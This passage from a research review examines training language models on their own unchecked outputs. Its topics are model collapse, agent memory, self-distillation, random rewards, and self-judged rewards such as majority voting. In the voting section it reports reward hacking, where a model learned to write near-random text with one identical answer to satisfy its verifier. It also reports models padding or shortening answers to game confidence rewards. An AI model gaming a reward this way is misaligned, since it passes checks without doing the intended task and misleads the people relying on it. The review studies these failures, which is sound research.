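accumulating: σ²*d*/(*T* − *d* − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²)

The sum in the second line never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. After 100 rounds, replacing the data each time has multiplied the first round's error by 100, while accumulating it has multiplied that error by 1.63. Accumulating helps because round *i* supplies only 1/*i* of the data, so its noise moves the weights by only 1/*i* as much, or 1/*i*² when squared. Having more data explains only part of the gain. If each round discards the old data and generates a new set as large as the accumulated one would have been, the factor is about 5.2 after 100 rounds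 and keeps growing without limit.

Accumulation worked less well in a model that generates faces, where the error still rose slowly and details such as glasses disappeared. *When Models Don't Collapse* proves that, for maximum likelihood, gradual accumulation can prevent collapse even as the original data's share of the total shrinks toward zero. It also proves that collapse can happen arbitrarily fast without certain technical assumptions.

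Both the experiments and the theorem measure fit to the original data. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote TinyStories, for example, so the "real" data that protected the models was itself machine-made. In the regression, the error is the distance from whatever rule produced the first labels. If a company's first 10,000 stored fixes all treat 2100 as a leap year, keeping them in the training data forever will keep every later model close to that mistake.

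### Eight meanings of one term

Part of the dispute over model collapse is about what the term means. *Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) reviews 28 papers on the subject and finds eight definitions. Some require loss on real data to rise, whether by any amount, catastrophically or without limit. Others concern shrinking variance, vanishing rare cases, blurred categories, or outputs unlike anything in the original data. The last concerns how much an extra example improves the model. None of the eight directly counts wrong answers.

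The same result can therefore count as collapse or not. One team retrained an image generator on a growing mixture and saw its error double by the fifth round and then level off. The team called this collapse because the error had risen, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited the same graph as evidence that accumulation avoids collapse, because the error had stopped rising. Definitions also shift within papers. In Shumailov and colleagues' theorem about bell curves, the expected distance from the original data grows without limit. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the wandering mean causes this growth, rather than the vanishing variance.

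They also ask how long collapse takes. In the simple copying process, the expected number of rounds until one option remains is proportional to the sample size times the entropy of the original data, a measure of their variety. For a single question with 100 answers per round, split 80 to 20, that comes to about 100 rounds. For all public text, perhaps a quadrillion tokens, it comes to trillions of rounds, each training a new model. These figures are for total collapse, and rare facts can vanish much sooner. A fact that appears once in the data has a 37% chance of vanishing in the next round, however large the dataset is. Schaeffer and colleagues also expect models to lose some rare cases, though they forecast that loss on real data will not rise catastrophically.

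The paper behind that forecast is not independent of the accumulation study, because Schaeffer worked on both. The forecast assumes that developers train each new model from scratch on a growing and increasingly well-filtered mixture of human and synthetic text, as large developers do. This assumption is reasonable for web text, and Live Science reported in 2026 that nobody had yet seen model collapse in a deployed system. It fits other kinds of training less well. For example, a company that fine-tunes its coding agent every month on only the latest logs is replacing its data instead of adding to it.

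Collapse also depends on where the synthetic data come from. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) calls it inevitable for models trained exclusively on synthetic data, which holds for a closed chain in which each model learns only from the last. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) studies networks of models that learn from one another. It finds that a model can train only on another model's outputs without collapsing, provided that model draws only on stable sources. A student trained on a fixed teacher's answers meets this condition, so it will not collapse, though it can still learn all of the teacher's errors.

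### One outside example per round

*Lost in Retraining* (Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi, 2025; later version in *Physical Review Letters*, May 2026) studies *exponential families*, a broad class of simple statistical models that includes the bell curve. Such a model, fitted by maximum likelihood, reproduces certain averages of its training data. When it trains only on its own samples, those averages drift at random until they reach a value they cannot leave, and the model has lost its variety. In several of these models, adding a single outside data point in each round prevents this, even if the model's own samples outnumber it a million to one.

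It works because the random steps partly cancel, while the outside point's pulls accumulate. With *M* self-made examples per round, chance moves the fit by about 1/√*M* in either direction, while the outside point pulls it by only about 1/*M*, but always toward the same place. Over *M* rounds, the random steps add up to about √*M* × 1/√*M* = 1 and the pulls to about *M* × 1/*M* = 1, so the two effects are about the same size.

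*Scientists come up with way to overcome AI 'Data Cannibalism'* (2026), King's College London's announcement of the published paper, describes one outside data point as enough in all cases. The preprint makes a weaker claim, that the benefit depends on the model and the source of the outside data. Both versions concern models far simpler than language models, though the university reports a similar effect in a basic kind of neural network.

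Preventing collapse also doesn't ensure that the model stays accurate. If a question has two possible answers and the outside source gives the right one 80% of the time, the paper's formula implies that one outside answer per round keeps the model from ever locking permanently onto either answer. But how often the model answers correctly still drifts widely, and in the long run it is right less than half the time in about 13% of rounds. With ten outside answers per round, the share of such rounds falls to about 0.2%.

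If the outside answer comes from a reliable check and is always right, the learner in this model eventually gives the right answer every time. The definition based on variance counts this as complete collapse, even though accuracy is perfect. If the outside answer always contains the leap-year mistake, the same mathematics shows that the learner ends up always wrong. Variety and correctness are separate properties, and most of the collapse literature is about variety. Researchers have also counted right answers over repeated rounds, for example by retraining code models under different review rules, but those results depend on the rule.

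### Agents that reuse their own past attempts

An agent can learn from its own outputs without any change to the model's parameters. Many agents have a *memory*, a store of past tasks and how the agent handled them. When a new task arrives, the system retrieves the most similar records and gives them to the model as examples. The store changes after every task. Researchers can measure correctness directly in this setting because they know the right answers to their test tasks.

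*How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested three agents, mostly running on GPT-4o-mini. One writes code to answer clinicians' questions about hospital records, one plans a car's path, and one identifies attacks on networks of connected devices. Each began with 100 or 180 stored examples and worked through 1,200 to 2,392 tasks. The researchers compared four kinds of memory: one that never changed, one that stored every attempt, one that stored what a language model judged good, and one that stored only attempts matching the known answer. The last stood in for careful human review. The figures are percentages of tasks the agent got right.

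| Memory | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never changed | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| Stored everything | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Stored what a model approved | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| Stored what matched the answer | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |

Storing everything hurt performance in two of the three cases and made almost no difference in the third. Storing only what a model approved helped a lot with hospital records, but in driving, the agent did worse than it did with a memory that never changed.

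The agents tend to repeat what they retrieve. The more closely a stored task resembled the new one, the more closely the new output resembled the stored output. Xiong and colleagues measured the harm from errors by rerunning the driving agent with the same retrieved tasks but with correct driving paths in place of its own. When the agent stored every output, or every output that a model approved, it fell further and further behind this error-free version. The gap closed when the agent used the strict check, and after about 2,000 tasks it was ahead of the error-free version.

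The researchers deleted records that had led to poor results when the agent reused them. This helped only when the results were judged accurately. Accuracy on network attacks rose from 63.3% to 67.7% when verdicts were based on the known answers, but fell from 60.7% to 53.1% when a language model gave the verdicts, because wrong verdicts also cause good records to be deleted.

Many newer systems store not only attempts but also lessons, such as a rule the agent has inferred from several tasks. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, describe how a faulty rule can return after it is deleted. The rule shapes an attempt, the system stores the attempt, and the agent later infers the same rule from that record. Their alternative keeps the attempts and their outcomes, works out new guidance for each task, then discards it. When they compared the two methods on two sets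 of tasks with two models, discarding the guidance beat storing it every time. The gap was largest for Llama-4-Scout on simulated household tasks, at 54.7% against 26.7%, and smallest for Qwen3-Coder-Next on the same tasks, at 96.0% against 92.7%.

The paper's title overstates its results. Across nine combinations of model and benchmark, an agent without memory averaged about 41%, compared with 49.0% for one that stored lessons, 53.5% for one that stored attempts, and 59.9% for the new method. So even the flawed memories helped on average. These memories also recorded whether each attempt had succeeded, so they were not wholly unchecked. Wang and colleagues found only correlations between old faulty rules and new ones, which are consistent with their explanation but don't prove it.

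An agent can learn a bad lesson from a task with a correct outcome. *Hippo* (2026) describes an agent that had to list the software projects with more than 100 stars (a mark of popularity) that a user had contributed to. There were none, so the correct answer was "N/A". The part of the system that wrote lessons could see this reference answer, and it stored the advice to return "N/A" when no project passes the threshold. On three related tasks, the agent retrieved this advice and answered "N/A" although qualifying projects existed, failing all eight attempts at each. A later version hid the reference answer and left lucky successes out of the comparison used to draw lessons. It produced the advice to sort the projects by stars and check the counts, and all the attempts succeeded. Because both changes were made at once, the case doesn't show which mattered.

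Several 2026 systems therefore test a memory before keeping it. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) lists one that validates practice attempts before storing them and another that accepts a new skill only if it helps on separate tasks. But such tests can also reject a sound memory, which, as *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) points out, deprives the agent of something it may need later.

A memory can also be right when the agent stores it and become wrong later. *Experience Rot* (2026) tested six models with outdated experience. When the experience came from their own earlier task, the agents succeeded in 46% of runs and checked their work by reading back what they had just written in only 30%. *Experience Rot* then replaced that experience with a hand-written record of the earlier task. When the record ended with a simple report of success, the agents read back their work in 17% of runs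 and succeeded in 58%. When it included the step of reading back the result, the agents copied that step in 84% of runs and succeeded in 88%.

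## Why has training on unchecked outputs sometimes worked?

Researchers have greatly raised models' scores by training them on data that nobody checked. In one experiment, a model got better at programming even though most of the data contained no usable code. These results are the best evidence against the view that training on unchecked data only passes on mistakes.

A score can rise for different reasons, though. Sometimes training draws out an ability that the model already had but used unreliably. It can also teach a weaker model the working habits of a stronger one, such as opening the relevant file before editing it, or add facts that the model did not have, such as whether the shop's courier delivers on Sundays. Wrong outputs matter least when the model already has the ability, and most when the outputs are its only source for a fact.

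### A model that improved on its own unchecked programs

In *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) at Apple had a model write one solution to each of about 10,000 competitive programming problems. They removed empty answers and one-line stubs but did not run any of the programs, then fine-tuned the same model on the rest. This *simple self-distillation* uses no teacher, tests or rewards.

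Qwen3-30B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, improved from 42.4% to 55.3% on LiveCodeBench v6, a set of 131 programming problems from February to May 2025, and from 18.3% to 33.6% on the hard problems. The other five models, from three families, gained between 2.1 and 7.5 points.

The share of problems that Qwen3-30B-Instruct solved at least once in five attempts rose from 53.5% to 71.6%, a bigger gain than for single attempts. If training had only made the model repeat one answer to each problem, extra attempts would have helped it less than before.

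### Locks and forks

A language model writes a program one token at a time, and Zhang and colleagues distinguish two kinds of position. At a *lock*, only one token is right, such as the value that must follow "if n ==". At a *fork*, several tokens are reasonable and lead to different solutions, such as starting a function with a loop or with a recursive call. At both, the model gives a little probability to a long tail of poor tokens.

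No single temperature suits both locks and forks. A low temperature reduces errors at locks but makes the model take the same approach at nearly every fork. Raising it lets the model explore at forks but introduces errors at locks, and even small risks of error there add up over a long program.

As an illustration, suppose that at a lock the model gives the right token 95% and fifty poor tokens 0.1% each. At a fork, it gives four good tokens 40%, 25%, 18% and 12%, and again fifty poor ones 0.1% each. Self-distillation then works as follows:

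1. Sampling at a temperature of 1.25 flattens both distributions. The right token at the lock falls to 83%, and the good tokens at the fork to 33%, 23%, 18% and 13%.
2. *Truncation* removes unlikely tokens before the model chooses. Here it keeps the smallest group of top tokens that together hold at least 80%. At the lock, the right token passes 80% alone, so all the poor ones go. At the fork, it takes all four good tokens to pass 80%, so all four stay.
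3. Fine-tuning on these samples teaches the model the cleaned-up distribution.
4. When someone runs the trained model at a high temperature, its choices at forks become more even, but the poor tokens do not come back at locks.

The table compares the trained model with the original, assuming the trained model learned the samples' distribution perfectly. The last two rows have the same total flattening, since 1.25 × 2 = 2.5.

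| | Right token at the lock | Good tokens at the fork |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 95% | 40%, 25%, 18%, 12% |
| Original model at temperature 2.5, with truncation | 30% | 16%, 13%, 12%, 10% |
| Trained model at temperature 2 | 100% | 32%, 26%, 23%, 19% |

None of these steps depends on whether a program works. Truncation keeps tokens to which the model already gave high probability, so the method helps where the model's most probable token is right. If the model puts 95% on the incorrect rule that every fourth year is a leap year, the same steps raise that to 100%.

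Changing the original model's temperature affected its score much less than training did. Qwen3-30B-Instruct scored between 41.3% and 43.5% across the temperatures that Zhang and colleagues tried. They kept each model's recommended truncation settings, so the search doesn't rule out better results with other settings. But they argue mathematically that any fixed combination of temperature and truncation faces the same compromise between locks and forks.

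### When most of the samples were unusable

The method still worked when most of the sampled programs were bad. Zhang and colleagues tested this by sampling at temperature 2 with no truncation. About 62% of the outputs contained no extractable code, and even promising ones often turned into a jumble of languages partway through. Training Qwen3-30B-Instruct on all of these outputs still raised its score from 42.4% to 48.1%.

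That figure comes from the best of 100 combinations of training stage and temperature, chosen by their scores on the test itself, so it somewhat overstates the gain. But 62 of the 100 beat the original model, so luck is unlikely to explain the improvement. The gain was less than half that of the normal method, and it disappeared when the team ran the trained model at temperatures of 1.3 or more.

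The result is strong evidence that the programs' correctness was not the main source of the improvement, but much weaker evidence that wrong programs are harmless. Gibberish is wrong in many different ways, like the random errors that mostly did not mislead Krestnikov's small models, whereas plausible programs with the leap-year mistake are all wrong in the same way. This experiment did not test what happens when many samples share such a mistake.

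The normal method also lowered some scores outside competitive programming, mostly in smaller models. Qwen3-4B-Instruct's score on a test of shell commands fell from 47.5% to 31.7%. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score on a mathematics competition fell from 4.7% to 0.3%, often because it wrote a block of code when the answer should have been a number. The scores of the two 30-billion-parameter Qwen models changed by about two points or less on such tests.

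These results all come from a single round of training, and early gains can reverse in later rounds, as they did with Generator B. Some forms of self-training don't work even for one round. Tests of another method, Self-Verified Distillation, showed that plain self-training can lower accuracy.

### Rewards from a coin flip

Reinforcement learning has produced an even stranger result. If a coin flip decides whether an answer gets a reward, right and wrong answers are equally likely to earn an above-average reward, so the updates should cancel out and the model should learn nothing.

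*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) tried this with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics. Before this training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems. The table shows how much its score rose under different rewards.

| What earned the reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The right answer | 29.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
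| A coin flip | 21.4 |
| Putting the final answer in a box | 13.8 |

For the second row, the researchers kept only questions that the model usually got wrong and rewarded it for giving its usual wrong answer. They suggest that this worked because many of the wrong answers were close to the right one and came from mostly sound reasoning. The model also had to give a clear final answer to get any reward.

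Random and wrong-answer rewards mostly failed on other model families. Llama and OLMo models barely improved, and some got worse. Shao and colleagues therefore looked for something Qwen2.5-Math already did before this training, and found that it wrote Python code in its reasoning in 65% of its answers, although it couldn't run the code. It got 60.9% of those answers right, and at most 35% of the others. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to more than 90%.

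The model could get much of this benefit without training. When the researchers made it begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python", its score rose to 64.4%. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu make the related criticism of such studies that if training is supposed to improve reasoning, it should at least beat a good prompt, which requires none.

Shao and colleagues attribute the effect of coin-flip rewards to *clipping*, a rule in their training method that limits how far each update can move a token's probability. Suppose the limit is 20% in either direction. For a token at 90%, the upper limit is 108%, which is above any possible probability, so clipping doesn't limit increases from rewards. The lower limit is 72%, so it does limit decreases from penalties. A token at 2% is limited in both directions, at 1.6% and 2.4%. Lucky and unlucky flips therefore don't quite cancel, and tokens that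 were already likely become more likely. When the researchers removed clipping, scores no longer rose reliably but went up or down by chance from run to run.

In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) offer another explanation, that Qwen had already seen the test problems. When given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the rest word for word 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On a newer set of problems, Qwen's rate was zero. The team then trained the model on newly generated arithmetic problems, and only rewards for correct answers produced steady gains. Random rewards made training unstable, and rewarding every wrong answer quickly damaged the model's arithmetic.

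They also found that the model's starting score was misleadingly low because the tests wrapped each question in a chat format the base model had not learned. Much of the apparent gain only raised the model's score to what it could already reach without that format.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes both accounts. It reports gains in models outside the Qwen family and argues that clipping has too small an effect to explain them. It proposes instead that a stronger model gives fewer wrong answers, so random rewards have fewer chances to reinforce a mistake.

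In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested random rewards on versions of OLMo-2 saved at different points in its original training. They used newly generated arithmetic problems, so leaked answers cannot be the whole explanation for any gains. Early on, even rewards for right answers barely helped. By the end of the main stage, which used mostly web text, the model solved only 2.5% of the problems. Rewards for right answers added an average of 79.5 points at that stage, while random rewards added 4.3. Shortly afterwards, when its developers had begun training it on more carefully chosen text, random rewards added an average of 26.8 points.

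To check that the later version wasn't just producing better answers to learn from, Mao and colleagues trained both versions on the same stored answers with the same random rewards. When the answers came from the earlier version, the earlier version gained 0.6 points on average and the later version gained 4.5. The later version evidently had something to draw on that the earlier one lacked.

They also replaced the questions with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, the score in the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, no run scored above 23%. The instruction contained no answers, but it indicated which of the model's abilities to use. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that the improvement may be shallow, for example if the model only learned to write out answers more reliably.

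The gains were erratic. For the best version, four of eight runs reached between 59% and 77.5%, and the other four contributed little to the average gain. Across twelve versions from that later stage, the average effect ranged from a gain of 26.8 points to a loss of 11.8. Without correct answers to test against, a developer could not tell a successful run from a failed one, so even this method needs an external check before anyone can safely use the result.

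*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, considers the cause still open because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping rules. In each of the competing explanations, the model draws on something it had before training with random rewards began, whether code-style reasoning, memorised answers or general mathematical skill. Shao and colleagues say in their revised abstract that such gains can occur without any genuine improvement in capability.

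### Learning from a stronger agent's unchecked work

A coding agent also needs practical skills, such as finding its way around a project and calling tools in the right format. In *SERA*, Shen, Tormoen and colleagues (2026) taught these skills to Qwen 3-32B by training it to imitate trajectories from a stronger model, GLM-4.5-Air. They did not run tests on the stronger model's work.

The teacher attempted each task twice. The first time, it received a randomly chosen function and a vague instruction about some type of bug related to it. It produced a *patch*, a list of changed lines, and then wrote a description of the change in the style of a pull request. The second time, it saw only the description and tried to make the same change again. Shen and colleagues scored the second patch, *P*₂, by the share of the first patch's lines that it reproduced:

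*r* = |*P*₂ ∩ *P*₁| / |*P*₁|

If the first patch changes ten lines and the second contains six of them, *r* is 0.6. A trajectory is "hard-verified" if *r* is 1, "soft-verified" if it is between 0 and 1, and "unverified" if it is 0.

They then trained models on sets of up to 7,400 trajectories, using different thresholds for *r*. They tested these models on SWE-bench Verified, which contains 500 real problems from Python projects, each with tests. The models did about equally well at every threshold, including *r* = 0. Training on the teacher's first attempts, which have no *r* value, gave similar results.

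*r* is a poor measure of correctness, so this result doesn't prove that checking doesn't matter. Two developers could fix the February bug in different ways with patches that share no lines, so a correct patch can have a low score. The first patch was also unchecked, so if the teacher makes the same leap-year mistake twice, in the same lines, *r* is 1 even though both patches are wrong. The experiment compared sets of patches that differed in how closely the teacher reproduced them, and nobody knows how many patches in each set worked.

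Shen and colleagues defend the measure with data from 1,036 evaluations on SWE-bench Verified, in which overlap and test results rose and fell together. The comparison uses averages over whole evaluations, so it doesn't show that overlap can identify a correct patch. The *r* = 0 set may also have included patches with some overlap. The paper describes it as the largest set, which suggests that it included every trajectory regardless of score.

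The statistics also don't rule out a real difference between the thresholds. The researchers trained or tested with three random seeds per condition, and a test for differences between the thresholds gave *p* = 0.066. If the threshold made no difference, results at least this uneven would occur about 7% of the time. By the paper's estimate, three seeds are too few to reliably detect effects smaller than two or three points.

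Shen and colleagues suggest that a model can still learn useful skills from a failed trajectory, such as how to turn an intention into a relevant edit. They compare their result with *Shape of Thought* (Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026), which similarly argues that for reasoning tasks, the overall character of the training examples can matter more than whether they are correct.

Two other results from the paper fit this explanation. Qwen 3-32B solved 24.4% of the problems before training and 33.5% after training on only 400 trajectories. Such a large gain from so few examples would be surprising if the model was learning about particular bugs. Removing the teacher's written reasoning and keeping only its tool calls lowered the trained model's score from 41.0% to 23.0%. The model seems to have learned mainly from how the teacher worked through a problem.

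The researchers also expect this benefit to run out, because a model that already has the basic skills may need correct code to improve further. They could not test this at their scale. With 7,400 trajectories, the student reached 44.0%, still below the teacher's 50.5%.

*Terminal-Universe* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides a better test of checking because the team ran the code. This team, from Alibaba and Tsinghua University, is different from the one behind *Reasoning or Memorization?*. They rebuilt working project folders from agents' stored trajectories and had a strong model, Qwen3.7-Max, solve new tasks in them. Another agent wrote tests for each task. They then trained Qwen3.5-27B on either all of Qwen3.7-Max's trajectories or only those that passed the tests.

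The scores below are from Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests agents on command-line tasks. Before training, the student scored 46.2%.

| Tasks | Trajectories used | Number | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within one project | All | 35,100 | 56.0% |
| Within one project | Passed the tests | 25,400 | 56.4% |
| Across two projects | All | 7,100 | 53.2% |
| Across two projects | Passed the tests | 3,500 | 55.4% |

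The teacher passed 72.3% of the single-project tasks and 49.2% of the harder ones. Although about half the attempts at the harder tasks had failed, training on all of them raised the student's score by seven points. Filtering made almost no difference on the single-project tasks. On the harder ones, it added 2.2 points with half the data, but this could be due to chance because scores varied by two to three points between runs of the same model. Filtering also removes the tasks that are hardest for the teacher, which may offset some of the benefit of removing mistakes.

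Another comparison from the same project is more relevant to companies that want to train on their agents' logs. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on 35,800 of the original stored trajectories, and its average score across two agent programs fell from 47.0% to 36.7%. They then had Qwen3.7-Max solve the same recovered tasks from scratch and trained on those trajectories, also without filtering, and the score rose to 52.1%.

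The trajectories that helped came from a single, much better teacher model, while those that hurt preserved the habits of whichever agents had produced the public data. Neither set had passed a check, so checking cannot explain the difference. Wu and colleagues did not measure how much of the damage came from wrong solutions and how much from weak or inconsistent ways of working.

### New facts

These experiments show that training on unchecked outputs can bring out abilities a model already has and transfer skills from a stronger model. They provide little evidence about whether it can teach a model new facts. Simple self-distillation changed the two 30-billion-parameter Qwen models' scores on a general-knowledge test by at most 0.3 points, as one would expect if it changed how the models used their existing abilities without adding knowledge.

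Another part of the SERA project is the closest thing to a test of learning facts. Shen and colleagues trained Qwen 3-32B on 8,000 trajectories from Django, a widely used tool for building websites. Most were unverified first attempts, and the rest had an *r* of at least 0.5. This model solved 52.2% of the Django problems in SWE-bench Verified, roughly matching its teacher's 51.2%. A model trained on 10,000 trajectories from many projects solved 45.6%. Shen and colleagues conclude that the Django-trained model had stored knowledge about Django in its parameters.

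If so, much of that knowledge probably came from Django's own developers. The teacher's tools returned the contents of real files, which became part of the trajectories. A student could learn from those files how Django is organised even if every final patch was wrong. The base model had probably also seen Django's public code already. The project did not test the student on details that the teacher got wrong, so it doesn't show whether the student also learned the teacher's mistakes.

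The shop's courier is a harder case. Suppose a support agent keeps wrongly telling customers that the courier delivers on Sundays, nothing else in the conversations contradicts the claim, and the company trains its next model on them. Self-distillation would make the false answer more consistent. A stronger teacher would not help unless it could look up the courier's timetable. Krestnikov's experiments with a consistent false rule are closer to this situation than any of the successes above, because the models in those experiments learned from scratch and had no earlier ability to fall back on.

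## Can a model judge which outputs are right?

Tests, experts and reference answers cost money, and for many tasks they don't exist. Developers therefore often let the model that produced the outputs choose which ones to train on. This *self-check* can use the model's confidence, a majority vote among its answers, or its reply when asked whether an answer is correct. The alternative is an *external check*, such as a test suite, whose results don't depend on the model being trained.

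Self-checks often raise a model's scores for a while. They can then fail because the verdicts change as the model changes, or because the judge makes the same mistakes as the generator. Freezing the judge keeps its verdicts from changing but doesn't correct its mistakes.

### Rewarding confidence

A language model assigns a probability to every token it writes, so measuring its confidence in an answer takes almost no extra computation. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) used five different rewards in reinforcement learning, four based on the model's confidence and one on majority voting. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small open model, on about 17,000 maths problems without using the answers.

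With every reward, the model's scores on other competition problems first rose and then fell. One measure multiplies the probabilities of all tokens, which favours short answers. Five tokens at 80% each multiply to 33%, while a hundred at 98% each give only 13%. The model trained on this reward ended up giving answers that were too short. Two other measures average the model's uncertainty over its tokens, and training on these taught the model to pad its answers with predictable, repeated text. The fourth measure and majority voting failed more slowly. Better settings delayed the decline, but even with the most stable settings, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

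He and colleagues argue that all these rewards strengthen whatever the model already prefers. Their mathematics is simplest for majority voting. If *p* is the probability of the most common answer, one full round of training would raise it to

*p*′ = *kp* / (*kp* + 1 − *p*)

where *k* is greater than 1 and depends on how strongly the training method penalises departures from the current model. With *k* = 2, an answer at 55% rises to 71%, then 83%, then 91%. Real training moves only part of the way each time, but in the same direction. The formula doesn't depend on whether the answer is right, so Generator B's wrong answers, at 55% on the harder kinds of question, would become near-certain too.

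An experiment by He et al. fits this account. They trained the model separately on each of 25 problems, rewarding it for confidence. In 22 cases, the model became more certain of its preferred answer, which stayed right or stayed wrong. In the other three, two wrong answers became right and one right answer became wrong.

But training could improve the model's answers to other problems even when it went badly on the training problem. In six further runs, the model trained on a problem for which the most rewarded attempt was mostly wrong, yet its answers to two unseen problems changed from wrong to right. As with the unchecked programs in simple self-distillation, training can draw out a general ability without teaching the model the right answer to the problem it trains on.

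### Rewarding agreement

*Test-time reinforcement learning* (TTRL) turns majority voting into a training loop:

1. The model answers the same question many times, for example 64.
2. The most common final answer becomes the label for that question.
3. Each attempt gets a reward of 1 if it ends in that answer and 0 if it doesn't.
4. Reinforcement learning makes the rewarded attempts more likely, and the changed model casts the next set of votes.

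Since the loop needs no reference answers, a developer can even run it on the test questions, which explains the name.

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, ran a nearly identical loop on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with 32 attempts at each problem. They trained the model on three collections of maths problems and tested it on other problems. Its peak score was roughly double its starting score with each collection. With two of the collections, voting did about as well as rewards based on the true answers. With the third, a difficult set called DAPO, voting reached about 75% of the score that true answers eventually gave.

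On DAPO, the score peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then fell steeply, while training on true answers kept improving the model. After the collapse, the model wrote nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. The loop rewards only agreement between attempts, and the easiest way to get agreement is to give one answer to everything, so the reward was close to perfect. This is *reward hacking*, which means satisfying the verifier without doing the intended task.

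Part of the early gains may have little to do with the accuracy of the votes, because the same model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, also gained 21.4 points from coin-flip rewards. That can't explain all of the improvement from voting, which also helps models that gained little from random rewards. In *CoVerRL* (Pan, Yan and colleagues, 2026), for example, TTRL raised a small Llama model's average first-attempt score on four tests from 22.8% to 30.0%.

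Pan and colleagues also tracked how rewards became less accurate as they trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base. The majority answer was right for about 70% of the questions, and this *label accuracy* did not improve. The *reward accuracy*, the share of attempts that received the correct reward, started near 95% and fell to about 80%.

Reward accuracy and label accuracy can differ because a wrong label still gives most wrong answers the right reward. Suppose that of 64 attempts, ten give the same wrong answer, four give the right one, and the other fifty are wrong in fifty different ways. The most common answer becomes the label, so the label is wrong. But the fifty scattered answers still get 0, as they should, and only 14 attempts get the wrong reward. If training then makes all 64 attempts give that most common answer, every reward is wrong. Most of the rewards had been right because the model's mistakes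 varied, and training for agreement removes that variety. Once every question has only one answer left, reward accuracy equals label accuracy.

Shafayat and colleagues tried three remedies. The first, stopping training early, works, but finding the right moment requires some questions with known answers, for which they used 1% of the collection. The second was to train only on the easiest third of the problems, which they could select by the size of the majority without knowing any answers. This prevented reward hacking through three passes over the data. The third was to collect all the votes from the original model before training and never update them. This made training much more stable, with similar scores. It stops the drift but doesn't correct the original model's majority errors, which remain in the fixed labels.

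### Why more questions can make it worse

Majority voting became less safe with more training data, the reverse of the usual effect. He et al. trained a model with it on sets of 32 to 16,384 problems, for 600 steps each. The model remained stable with 32 or 128 problems but consistently hacked the reward with 512 or more.

Stability did not depend on the votes being right. In one run, the majority answers used as labels were wrong for almost all of the 32 problems at the start and for all of them after 100 steps, yet the model's scores on other problems still rose. He and colleagues suggest that with so few problems, training changes the answers to those problems and little else.

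Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, offers a mathematical explanation. Take questions with two possible answers, + and −, and let the model vote with three attempts. If it gives + with probability *p*, the average push toward + is

*F* = *p*(1 − *p*)(2*p* − 1)

The push is zero at 50%, strongest at about 79%, and fades as the model becomes certain. Suppose half the questions lean toward + and half toward −, so that the pushes cancel. Some parameters affect all the answers at once, for example by setting a general tendency to write +. If chance moves these shared parameters slightly toward +, the push toward + grows on the questions that lean that way, and the push toward − weakens on the rest. The shift therefore keeps growing while the answers are still uncertain, but dies out once most answers are beyond 79%.

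The outcome depends on which happens first. With *N* questions, each gets only 1/*N* of the training, so a larger set takes longer to become certain, while the shared parameters receive the signal from every question. Collapse sets in above roughly

*N* = ln(1/δ) / (λ² ln(*F*\*/*F*₀))

where δ is the size of the initial chance shift, λ measures how strongly the shared parameters affect each answer, *F*\* is the strongest possible push (about 0.096), and *F*₀ is the push at the starting confidence. By this formula, a model that starts at 70% confidence can train on about five times as many questions as one that starts at 60%.

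Ding confirmed the pattern in simulations and tested it in a small Transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Removing the shared direction prevented collapse entirely, and restoring it brought collapse back, which is good evidence for the mechanism in a toy network. The theory could rank the Transformer runs by risk, but its predictions of which would collapse were right no more often than a rule that always predicts collapse.

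### Code models that reviewed their own programs

A company that trains each coding agent on its predecessor's work would repeat a cycle of generating, selecting and training. Song and colleagues ran this cycle for five rounds with four code models. In each round, the current model wrote programs for a fixed set of prompts, a review rule selected 5,000 of them, and the model trained on those for 3,000 steps.

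One rule accepted everything. Two external rules accepted programs that Python could compile, or programs that were at least 50 tokens long and not too repetitive. The two self-checks ranked 20,000 programs and kept the top quarter. One ranked them by perplexity, preferring programs that the model itself found most predictable. The other presented each program to the model and compared the probabilities of two verdicts:

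score = log P("good") − log P("bad")

The table shows the percentage of problems each model solved in one attempt, before training and after five rounds. HumanEval+ and MBPP+ are sets of short Python problems with tests.

| Model and test | Start | No review | Compiles | Length and repetition | Perplexity | Good or bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder, HumanEval+ | 17.1 | 7.3 | 7.9 | 6.1 | 6.1 | 10.4 |
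| StarCoder2-3B, HumanEval+ | 27.4 | 10.4 | 8.5 | 9.2 | 8.5 | 12.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, HumanEval+ | 37.2 | 4.3 | 9.8 | 8.5 | 8.5 | 12.2 |
| Code Llama-7B, HumanEval+ | 28.7 | 13.4 | 17.1 | 11.0 | 13.4 | 15.9 |
| SantaCoder, MBPP+ | 29.4 | 1.9 | 3.4 | 6.9 | 3.2 | 5.8 |
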